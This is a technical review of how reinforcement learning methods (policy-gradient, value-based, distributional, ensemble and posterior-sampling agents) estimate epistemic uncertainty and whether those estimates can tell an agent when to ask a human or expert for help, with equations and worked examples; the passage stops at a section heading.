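# Which reinforcement learning methods know when to ask for help: epistemic uncertainty as a signal for deferral

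## What an uncertainty estimate must do to trigger help, and how that is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. This approach has produced leading players of chess, Go and the video game Dota 2, and engineers also use it to train robots, driving systems and language models. Lockwood and Si (2022) point out in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the standard algorithms quantify little or none of the uncertainty in the agent or its environment, and that the agents can fail in new situations.

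One remedy is deferral, in which the agent hands a decision, or control for a time, to a human or other expert. The obvious trigger for deferral is an estimate of the agent's own uncertainty. Families of reinforcement learning methods produce very different estimates, and some produce none unless an engineer adds one.

### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent picks an action a in the environment's current state s. The environment then returns a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, often a set of probabilities that depends on the state. Training aims for a high return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on. This sum is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example with γ = 0.99 from Murphy's overview,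 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route to the same goal scores higher.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For the best possible policy, Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

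Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the exit and γ = 0.9, the step out of the last cell has a Q-value of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the step before that 0.81.

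A Q-value is an average, so it does not measure uncertainty. A Q-value of 50 may belong to an action that always returns 50, one that returns 0 or 100 with equal chance, or one that training never covered and for which the network happens to output 50.

Five families of methods recur in the evidence. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjust the probabilities with which the agent chooses actions. Value-based methods, such as DQN (the deep Q-network), learn the Q-value of each action and pick the action with the highest. Distributional methods learn the whole probability distribution of the return, not only its mean. Ensembles train several separately initialised networks on the same task and use their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. Posterior sampling draws one plausible model or value function from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true.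 The families overlap, since an ensemble can be combined with almost any of the others. Of the 14 uncertainty-aware agents that Lockwood and Si tabulate, ten use several Q-networks or output heads, and only one starts from PPO.

### Ignorance and chance

More relevant experience would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data or knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. Lockwood and Si give chess as an example of a game with no aleatoric uncertainty and poker as one with plenty. In the game StarCraft II, fog hides parts of the map, and no amount of training lets an agent see through it.

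Suppose an agent can encounter two states. State A gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the agent has visited it 1,000 times. The reward has a standard deviation of 50, which further visits will not change. But the agent's estimate of the average reward has a standard error of only about 1.6, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of visits (50/√1000). State B gives a fixed reward, but the agent has never visited it. The agent's prior belief about that reward has a standard deviation of 30, entirely because it doesn't know what the reward is.

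An agent that asks for help when the total spread exceeds 40 will ask at A but not at B, while one that asks when epistemic uncertainty exceeds 10 will ask at B but not at A. The request at A is wasted because nobody can predict the coin flip, and 1,000 visits have left little else to learn about the payout. Because the spread at A stays at 50, the first agent will ask again on every future visit, whereas a single visit to B is enough to learn what B pays.

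Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this distinction into testable requirements. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and at test time it should be higher in environments very different from that one. An agent that samples its actions according to epistemic uncertainty should also learn faster and generalise better than one that samples according to aleatoric uncertainty. They also note a tension between detecting new environments and generalising to them. An agent that copes well in a new environment doesn't need to signal high uncertainty there, so the estimate should be high where the agent fails to generalise, rather than in every new environment.

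The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the split between the two kinds of uncertainty as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, the coin at A is pure chance to an agent that sees only the payout. If the agent also had a sensor that measured the toss, some of that chance would count as ignorance instead.

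*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the phrase "more data" in the usual definition is too loose. In its construction, a hidden fair coin determines what happens in region 1 but has no influence on region 0, and all the training data come from region 0. None of the uncertainty about region 1 is aleatoric, yet it stays at exactly one bit however long training continues. A single observation in region 1 removes it, which is why the definition above specifies *relevant* experience. This is close to the ideal case for deferral, because the agent gains nothing from further training on region 0 and a great deal from one answer by somebody who knows region 1.

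### When to ask, and what asking costs

Under the simplest deferral rule, the agent computes a score u(s) in every state and asks for help when u(s) exceeds a threshold τ. Raising τ reduces needless requests, which take up the expert's time and attention, but lets more mistakes through.

Most designers set τ from data. *When to ASK* (2026), in which an agent consults a language model, bases it on the uncertainty observed during training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues recorded scores while an agent played its training version of a video game, then used percentiles of those scores as thresholds in a changed version. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares each score with a percentile of the agent's recent scores. This moving threshold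 adapts to conditions, but some share of recent scores always lies above the percentile, so the agent will keep asking for help even where nothing is unfamiliar.

The burden of providing help varies so much between applications that Trinh and colleagues left it out of the agent's reward and reported performance at every frequency of asking. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) includes it as a penalty. The agent decides at every step whether it or the expert acts, so it must also judge when to take control back. Each step under the expert subtracts α times the expert's average reward per step, with α between 0 and 1. If the expert typically gets a reward of 10 in 50 steps, the average is 0.2, and at α = 0.5 each step of help subtracts 0.1. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task ends up with a total reward of about zero. The paper scores each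 agent at six values of α and takes the area under the resulting curve.

Help is worth asking for when the agent would otherwise err, the error matters and the expert would do better. Epistemic uncertainty is mainly informative about the first condition, so even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not be enough to decide when to ask. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) gives two examples. Advice changes nothing in an unseen state that has one obviously best action, while a familiar state can still be critical because a small error in the estimated values changes the agent's choice between two actions with very different outcomes.

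*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact deferral rule for a simpler case, classification, where one model may pass an input to a second model that needs more compute. Let p₁ and p₂ be the first and second models' chances of being right on a given input, and let c be the penalty for deferring. The expected loss is 1 − p₁ if the first model keeps the input and 1 − p₂ + c if it defers, so deferring lowers the expected loss exactly when p₂ − p₁ > c. With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the first model should defer. If the labels are so noisy that both models are right one time in ten, it should keep the input, but a rule that looks only at the first model's confidence would defer. Such a rule also goes wrong when the second model is a specialist that is weak on the inputs that are hard for the first, and under distribution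 shift (a difference between the conditions of training and those of use), where confidence estimates become unreliable. The rule is optimal when the second model's error rate is the same on every input. A supervisor who is nearly always right comes close to meeting that condition, which is the best argument for asking for help based on uncertainty alone.

The same logic holds for numerical predictions. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking is worthwhile when the expected reduction in squared error exceeds the fee. For sequential decisions, Shihab and colleagues built a controller that predicts the possible answers before asking and estimates how much each would improve the return. It then subtracts a margin for error and asks only if the remainder covers the cost of asking. In a test in a small simulated world with language models as advisers, a rule based on epistemic uncertainty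 alone did worse than never asking. The uncertainty score passed the threshold for asking in essentially every state, and the advisers were often wrong.

Some designers argue that chance can also justify a request. The driving method requests help when either kind of uncertainty is high, because an intersection with a blocked view calls for caution even if the agent has crossed many such intersections. *When to ASK* proposes that a language model's general knowledge can break ties when the cues conflict. In both cases, the request is worthwhile because the expert has a better view, safer habits or background knowledge that the agent lacks. No expert has such an advantage at state A, and a trigger based on aleatoric uncertainty cannot distinguish the coin there from the blocked intersection.

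### Four measures

AUROC is the most common measure of novelty detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) case, meaning a state or transition unlike those met in training, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. If A is the familiar case and B the OOD one, total spread has an AUROC of 0 because it is higher for A, while epistemic uncertainty has an AUROC of 1 because it is higher for B. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on the agent's performance, so a detector can score well by flagging states that the agent handles perfectly. It also doesn't account for how rare OOD cases are. For example, if one step in a thousand is OOD, 10,000 steps contain ten OOD cases. With a threshold that catches 90% of OOD steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, the agent makes nine useful requests and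 about 500 useless ones.

A plot of return against request rate comes closer to measuring what a user wants. The request rate is the share of time steps at which the agent asks for help, and each threshold gives one point on the curve. If one method's curve lies above another's at every rate, the first method is better whatever the penalty for asking. A user who knows the penalty per request can subtract the total penalty from the return at each point. However, the plot depends on the quality of both the signal and the expert, because a better expert raises every curve. The return is also an average, so a rare disaster may barely change it.

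Help from a better player raises an agent's return even when it arrives at arbitrary moments, so an improvement over never asking is not evidence that the uncertainty estimate works. The agent must outperform a random-request baseline, which asks at the same average rate but with a fixed probability whatever it observes. Simulated agents have often failed to do so. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places this baseline between an agent that never asks and one that always does. Shihab and colleagues matched the number of calls exactly and added a second control, a fixed schedule that makes the same number of calls early in the run. Neither control shows how much better an agent could do. To find that upper limit, both Trinh and colleagues and Danesh and colleagues trained a help-requesting policy directly on the test conditions, which no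 deployed agent could do.

Calibration is agreement between stated uncertainty and actual error, so 90% intervals should contain the truth 90% of the time. It matters for deferral because a threshold of τ = 10 is useless if a score of 10 goes with errors of 100. In experiments by Shihab and colleagues, intervals for the value of a request had a target coverage of 90%. They covered only 47% of cases in the states where the decision was at stake, and calibrating separately by group raised that to 85%. An alternative interval had mathematically guaranteed coverage but was so wide that the controller never asked. Coverage therefore has to be judged together with interval width, and an average over all states can hide poor coverage in the few where the decision is at stake.

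### What can change between training and use

A situation can be unfamiliar in several ways. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which part of the interaction changes, and includes an example of each in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal.

| What changes | Before | After |
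|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Reward | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −0.1, −1 and +1 |
| Observation | Local view centred on the agent | The same view, shifted by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | Actions follow from the network's exact outputs | Actions follow from rounded outputs |

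The agents kept learning after each change, so the experiment measured recovery, not requests for help. DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, which harmed PPO most, so a ranking of method families under one kind of change may not hold under another.

Some detectors also cannot detect certain shifts. A score computed only from the view of the grid cannot reflect a new reward scheme, because the view stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues describe a subtler case. At first, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left, and its camera works normally. Later, it starts only 30% of its runs on the left, and the camera is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both situations, so the change can be detected only once the agent moves.

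The following sections group the evidence by type. Theory can establish what an uncertainty score measures when its assumptions hold. Experiments with noise test whether the score distinguishes random outcomes, such as a coin flip, from unvisited states. Novelty benchmarks test whether it rises under particular shifts, and calibration studies test whether its size is meaningful. A score can pass all these tests without showing that asking for help would have been useful. Help-seeking experiments test that directly, mostly with simulated experts, and trials with robots and cars add physical risk and, in some cases, real people. The same problem arises with language models, where the action is a piece of text.

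## Theory: what the built-in numbers of policy-gradient, value-based and distributional agents measure

A trained agent already computes numbers that look like confidence, such as the probability of its chosen action or the width of its predicted return distribution. Using one of them to trigger deferral would require no change to the agent. But unlike epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty these numbers indicate may not vanish with unlimited experience, may not rise in unseen states, or both, and the reasons differ from one number to another.

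### Policy-gradient methods: preference between actions

A policy network outputs one number per action, the logit θ(s, a), and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, a′)

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. Logits of 4.6 and 0 give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and so do logits of 104.6 and 100, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

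Training raises the logits of actions that do better than the agent's average in that state. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better, where V(s) is the expected return from s under the current policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined PPO by an objective with three terms, which the agent maximises on average over its recent experience:

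min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − c₁(V(s) − target)² + c₂H(s)

Here ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and the constants c₁ and c₂ set the weight of the other two terms. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage earns no further credit above 0.6. The clip restrains the size of each update. The middle term trains the critic, a network that estimates V(s). The last term is the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random:

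H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy is zero when one action has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all actions are equally likely. The probability of the most likely action is closely related to entropy, and with two actions it ranks states in exactly the reverse order.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out where such training leads if the agent stores a separate logit for every state and action and follows the exact gradient. The gradient for one logit is

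d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in s. Nothing in this product depends on how well the agent knows the advantage.

Without an entropy bonus, the probability of a uniquely best action approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0. If several actions tie for best, only their combined probability approaches 1, and the split among them depends on the initial policy. For example, if a state has only two actions and they are equally good, both advantages are zero, so the logits don't change. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 keeps them, and its entropy stays at 0.325 nats.

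With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the policy in a one-step problem converges instead to the softmax of the expected rewards divided by λ. In longer problems, Q-values that include future entropy replace the rewards. The policy's entropy then depends on how close the actions' values are relative to λ, which the engineer sets. Two equally good actions each get a probability of one half, and the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 however often the agent has tried both. If one action is better by 0.1, the entropy is 0.58 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.0005 at λ = 0.01, although the agent has the same information in both cases.

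In a state that training never reaches, d(s) is zero, so a stored logit keeps its initial value. If all logits start at zero, every unseen state has maximum entropy, while a well-practised state with one clearly best action has almost none. This is the best theoretical argument for using entropy as a novelty score, which *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposes for policy-gradient agents. Even then, a familiar state with two equally good actions has the same entropy, 0.693, as a state the agent has never seen.

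The argument also holds only if each state has its own logits. In a neural network, states share weights, so training on one state changes the logits everywhere. Suppose a network learns to steer from one input x, which ranged from −1 to 1 in training, and its two logits differ by 2x. The preferred action has probability 0.88 at x = 1, the edge of that range, and 0.99995 at x = 5, far outside it. If the probabilities in an unseen state are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056. An agent that asks for help when entropy exceeds 0.5 would never ask there, but would ask on every visit to the familiar fork.

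Scores that depend on the size of the logits, and not only on their differences, have a further weakness, because policy-gradient training does not directly raise the logits' overall level in familiar states. If each logit is a separate parameter, the exact gradient leaves their sum in each state unchanged, since the advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities sum to zero. In a network, the overall level comes from initialisation and from the side effects of shared weights.

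With continuous actions, such as motor torques, entropy can be even less informative. Schulman and colleagues used a network that outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian, ½ ln(2πeσ²), depends only on its standard deviation σ, so if the agent learns one σ for all states, the entropy is the same in every state.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues against interpreting a policy trained with an entropy bonus as the agent's belief about which action is optimal. This interpretation, which comes from research known as "RL as inference", would make the action probabilities epistemic. The paper's example is a one-step problem. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. All other actions give slightly less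 than 1.

If there are ten actions, the others pay 0.99, and λ = 1, the softmax policy picks action 2 about 4% of the time, although the agent assigns a 50% probability to action 2 being best. The entropy is 2.28. A single try reveals what action 2 pays, after which the entropy is 2.22 if the payoff is low and 2.23 if it is high. The try removes all the epistemic uncertainty but barely changes the entropy, because nearly all of the entropy came from nine well-known actions of almost equal value. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) also concludes that the framework ignores epistemic uncertainty, and Mei and colleagues make the same point about the exploration that an entropy bonus encourages.

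By default, the critic outputs a single value with no margin of error. It is trained to minimise squared error. For a random return G with mean m, the expected squared error of a prediction V is (V − m)² + Var(G), which is smallest at V = m. In state A of the previous section, which pays 0 or 100 with equal probability, the critic converges to 50, and its average squared error stays at 2,500 however long it trains. In an unseen state, its output is an extrapolation. Bykovets and Metz (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, distinguish uncertainty about the value from uncertainty about the policy. They tested techniques for estimating both, and noted that methods like PPO have rarely adopted them. When engineers add an uncertainty estimate to an agent with both policy and critic networks, they generally attach it to the critic, according to Lockwood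 and Si.

### Value-based methods: a best guess of the average

DQN trains its Q-values by reducing the squared difference between two of its own predictions:

L(θ) = (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

θ stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. The quantity inside the brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the agent's estimate of the return after one more step minus its earlier estimate. As with the critic, squaring the error drives the prediction towards an average. Given unlimited visits to every state and action, a table of Q-values converges to the expected returns, but it does not record how many visits produced each value.

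Like policy entropy, the gap between the best and second-best Q-values does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Under an entropy bonus, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the gap between their Q-values divided by λ, so the gap and the entropy carry the same information when there are only two actions. A small gap can occur in a well-explored state, where Q-values of 10.0 and 9.9 after a million visits mean that the two actions are about equally good. A large gap can occur in a state the agent has never seen, where values of 50 and 10 are not evidence that the first action is better. When the values are accurate, the gap is still useful because it equals the expected return lost by choosing the second-best action by mistake.

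An agent's ignorance does bias its Q-values. Lockwood and Si explain that the maximum over noisy estimates tends to exceed the true maximum. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.5. The agent then expects 1.5 from a state worth 0, and it can't tell from the Q-value alone that the estimate is too high.

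The temporal-difference error measures surprise, and it fails as an estimate of missing knowledge because it can be large when the agent has nothing left to learn and zero when its values are badly wrong. In state A, a perfectly trained agent has an error of +50 or −50 on every visit, because the outcome depends on a coin flip. In an unseen region, suppose that two successive states are both worth 0, but the network's best values for them are 9 and 10. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, the two mistakes cancel and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The agent also needs the reward and the next state to compute the error, so it can do so only after it has acted, when it is too late to ask about that action.

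Attaching a margin of error to each Q-value and keeping the same kind of loss doesn't solve the problem either. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) considers a state that always leads to a second state, without reward. The agent believes the second state's value is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it should believe the same about the first. But if training treats the two values as independent and minimises their expected squared difference, any spread in the belief about the first state adds to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when that belief has mean μ and a standard deviation of zero. For example, an agent that is unsure whether the second state is worth 5 or 15 becomes certain that the first is worth 10.

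### Distributional methods: the randomness of the return

Distributional methods produce a spread as well as an average, so they come closest to what a deferral rule seems to need. They replace the expected return with the random return Z and apply a version of the Bellman equation to its whole distribution:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(s′, a′)

The randomness comes from the reward R, the move to the next state and action, and the return from there on. A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each method must store a simplified form.

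Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, used 51 fixed possible returns, called atoms, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. For each action, the network outputs a probability for every atom through a softmax. This categorical method, known as C51, learns from one observed step as follows:

1. In the next state, compute the mean return of each action from its atom probabilities and select the action with the highest mean.
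2. Move each atom z of that action's distribution to r + γz, and cut off anything beyond −10 or 10.
3. Split the probability of each moved atom between the two nearest fixed atoms, with more going to the closer one. For r = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the atom at 4 moves to 4.5, so 75% of its probability goes to the atom at 4.4 and 25% to the one at 4.8.
4. Adjust the network so that its distribution for the original state and action moves closer to the result, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

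*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. Each output estimates a quantile, the value below which a given share of returns falls. With four outputs, the shares are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

The quantile loss makes each output settle at its own share. Let u be a sampled return minus the estimate. The loss is

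p · u if u is positive, and (1 − p) · |u| if u is negative

For p = 0.9, an estimate that is 10 too low gives a loss of 9, while one that is 10 too high gives a loss of 1, so training pushes the estimate up. It stops when p times the probability of a return above the estimate equals (1 − p) times the probability of one below, which happens where a share p of returns falls below the estimate. In a full task, the agent uses r plus γ times each of the next state's quantiles as the samples instead of waiting for the complete return.

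For state A, the four outputs converge to 0, 0, 100 and 100. Their standard deviation is 50, the true spread of the payout. Convergence is well established for a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeated exact updates converge to the true distribution of the return. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues proved that the categorical method converges when it learns from samples. Dabney and colleagues proved that exact updates with quantiles also converge. Learning therefore makes the estimate of the return's randomness more accurate but does not reduce that randomness.

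When the policy is still improving, even this limit is not guaranteed. The means converge to the optimal Q-values, but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which one action yields a reward of 0 and another yields +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so both are optimal. Under a particular tie-breaking rule, the standard deviation of the predicted distribution one state earlier alternates forever between 0 and 1, even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

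### The objection to using return spread as epistemic uncertainty

Osband and colleagues object that distributional methods learn the wrong distribution for judging what an agent knows. Their example is a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. If an agent initially considers every bias equally likely, its belief about the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.29, which falls to 0.10 after ten heads and ten tails and to 0.016 after 500 of each. A distributional method instead learns the distribution of outcomes, half tails (0) and half heads (1), whose standard deviation stays at 0.5 however many times the coin is flipped.

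They then calculate how much reward the agent loses through this confusion. One action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and another always gives 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. The agent knows these rewards and probabilities. It uses Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling), which draws a value for each action and takes the action with the higher draw. Because the agent is certain of the average rewards, correct draws are always 0.5 and 1 − ε, and it takes the better action every time. If it mistakenly draws from the return distributions, half of the first action's draws are 1, so it takes the worse action half the time. With ε = 0.1, it loses an average of 0.2 per step indefinitely. The same confusion causes the needless requests at state A.

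Bellemare and colleagues write that their distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interactions and does not measure uncertainty about the environment. Dabney and colleagues likewise warn that theirs does not measure uncertainty in the value estimate. The objection is to using the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which the name "distributional" encourages.

Nothing in the training ensures that the spread is large in unfamiliar states, though if it happened to be, it would still be useful in environments with little randomness. Two networks that have learned nothing yet can have very different spreads. A freshly initialised categorical network with logits near zero spreads its probability evenly over the 51 atoms, for a standard deviation of 5.9, while a freshly initialised quantile network with all outputs near zero has almost no spread. *Diverse Projection Ensembles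 for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) trained a categorical and a quantile model on the same few points. The predicted distributions differed visibly where data were sparse, so the width there reflects how the engineer chose to represent a distribution.

Ranking states by the spread of their quantiles may even give the reverse of the order that deferral needs. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019) treats the network's weights as uncertain and defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance across quantiles after averaging each quantile over all plausible weights. Without data, every quantile has the same average, so this variance is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic. A state the agent has never seen would then have the same variance as a perfectly predictable one.

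The spread is not a clean measure of chance either. The Atari games in the study by Bellemare and colleagues were deterministic, yet many learned distributions were wide and close to Gaussian. The researchers attribute this to the repeated splitting of probability between atoms. In the example above, the split turns a guaranteed return of 4.5 into a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.17, and each further step back in time adds more spread. Missing information also contributes. In Pong, the agent could not observe the exact timing of a reward, so its prediction had two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received.

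### The case for using them anyway

The strongest practical argument for using these built-in numbers is that they require little extra computation. Entropy and Q-value gaps come from outputs that the agent already computes for every decision. A distributional agent is somewhat slower to train, as C51 ran at roughly 75% of DQN's speed, but engineers have reason to choose one even if they don't need an uncertainty signal. Within 50 million frames of play, C51 had overtaken a fully trained DQN on 45 of 57 Atari games. The spread can be calculated from the return distribution that the agent predicts, whereas an ensemble requires training several networks.

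Entropy also has an advantage over return spread because, in the limit of training, noise in the reward does not inflate it. If state A offered the coin flip and a second action that always gave a reward of 20, the policy would learn to choose the coin flip almost always, and its entropy would be close to zero.

Return spread can also mark danger in states that the agent knows well. Bellemare and colleagues give an example from Space Invaders in which three of the available actions fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The predicted return distributions for those actions put substantial probability on zero, while those for the safe actions do not. Clements and colleagues argue that aleatoric uncertainty can be more informative than epistemic uncertainty for cautious behaviour, because it lets the agent plan for every outcome. For example, a surgeon may want to take over a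 delicate step that a robot has performed a thousand times if one attempt in fifty goes badly. The robot has little left to learn about the step, but the surgeon may fail less often.

But variance is a crude measure of danger because it counts good surprises as well as bad ones. An action that returns 0 or 100 has the same variance as one that returns 100 or 200. Their lower quantiles differ, and QR-DQN outputs quantiles directly. Osband and colleagues, who object to using the return distribution as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, concede that epistemic uncertainty is an equally poor stand-in for the return distribution when an agent cares about risk. A designer who wants an agent to ask for help with both hazards and unfamiliar situations needs two scores, and the built-in numbers can supply only the one for hazards.

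The table applies each signal to four states. In the known and safe state, one action is clearly best and its outcome is certain. The known and random state is the version of A with a second action that gives a reward of 20. The novel and harmless state is a room whose only new feature is its wall colour. The novel and dangerous state has an unfamiliar drop in the floor. Training did not set any values for the two novel states, so most signals there depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

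| Signal | Known and safe | Known and random | Novel and harmless | Novel and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Near zero | Near zero | Anything from zero to the maximum | Anything from zero to the maximum |
| Critic's value | Correct average | Correct average, no sign of the coin | Extrapolated | Extrapolated, possibly high |
| Gap between Q-values | Large | 30, the difference between the averages | Extrapolated | Extrapolated |
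| Temporal-difference error | Near zero | 50 in size on every coin flip | Available only after acting | Available only after acting, perhaps after the fall |
| Spread of the return | Small | 50 for the coin flip, permanently | Depends on network and representation | Depends on network and representation |
| Ideal epistemic score | Low | Low | Low if the agent's skill carries over, otherwise high | High |

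## Theory: how ensembles and posterior sampling represent missing knowledge

A standard agent doesn't compute any quantity that is guaranteed to rise in a state it has never visited. Ensembles and posterior sampling are meant to provide one. Both represent several value functions, or several models of the environment, that fit the agent's experience about equally well. These candidates agree on the values that experience determines and can differ on the rest, although they are not guaranteed to.

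### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble of K networks gives K estimates of each Q-value, Q₁(s, a) to Q_K(s, a). If Q̄ is their average, the ensemble variance is

Var(s, a) = (1/K) · Σ (Q_k(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

Estimates of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a variance of 0.4, while estimates of −10, 5, 20, 35 and 60 have a variance of 586. In state A, every network's estimate moves towards the average payout of 50, so the variance between the estimates shrinks even though the payout stays random.

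The best-known agent of this kind comes from Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*. It works as follows:

1. Build one network whose early layers feed K separate output heads. Each head starts from its own random weights and outputs a Q-value for every action.
2. At the start of an episode, pick a head at random. Until the episode ends, take the action to which that head gives the highest value.
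3. Draw a random flag of 0 or 1 for each head and store the flags with the episode's data. A head learns only from episodes for which its flag is 1.
4. Train each head with DQN's loss, using an older copy of the same head to compute its target.

The last step preserves uncertainty as it passes from one state to the state before it. Each head computes its target from its own estimate of the next state's value, so heads that disagree about a state also disagree about the one before it. Chenreddy and Delage warn in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a target shared by all heads can remove this disagreement unless early stopping, a prior or some other constraint prevents it.

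The variance formula contains no measure of distance from the training data. Members differ in an unseen state only because they started from different weights, learned from different samples of the data or contain different fixed random parts. In their Atari experiments, Osband and colleagues found that the probability of a flag being 1 hardly affected the results, so they set it to 1 to save computation. All ten heads then learned from identical data, and their differences came from their initial weights and the effects of training on separate targets. The researchers were surprised that this was enough and cautioned that it would not be in every situation. Sharing the early layers also reduces diversity, but it kept the slowdown relative to DQN to only about 20%.

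When ensemble members extrapolate in the same way, the ensemble looks certain even where it has no data. If every reward so far has been zero, every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards, and all the members may learn to output zero everywhere, including in a room with a pit that the agent has never entered. Or suppose that each member is a straight line fitted to data that follow y = 2x for x between −1 and 1. All members then predict 10 at x = 5, with no variance. This prediction is right if the relationship stays linear outside that range, but the members' agreement is not evidence that it does.

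Adding members doesn't fix this. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger (2026) argues that an ensemble's size and the quality of its diversity both limit it, and reports that small ensembles whose members were deliberately designed differently explored better than larger uniform ones.

For very wide networks, the variance can be written down exactly. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, give this expression for infinitely many infinitely wide networks with suitable random priors:

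Var(x) = Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Θ(X, x)

X stands for the training inputs. Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. If there is a single training input and each input has similarity 1 with itself, the variance at a new input is 1 − k², where k is the similarity between the new input and the training input. The variance is 0.19 for k = 0.9 and 0.99 for k = 0.1.

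The formula doesn't use the rewards, so noise in them cannot inflate the variance. But the variance also doesn't shrink gradually with repeated visits, as it should. After one visit to state A that gave a reward of 100, the variance at A is zero, even though the result of one coin flip is a poor estimate of the average reward. The similarity k comes from the network's architecture, not the task, so whether a new wall colour counts as unfamiliar doesn't depend on whether wall colour matters. Networks of ordinary width learn features from their rewards, so they can deviate from this ideal in either direction.

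### Fixed random priors and a case where the answer is exact

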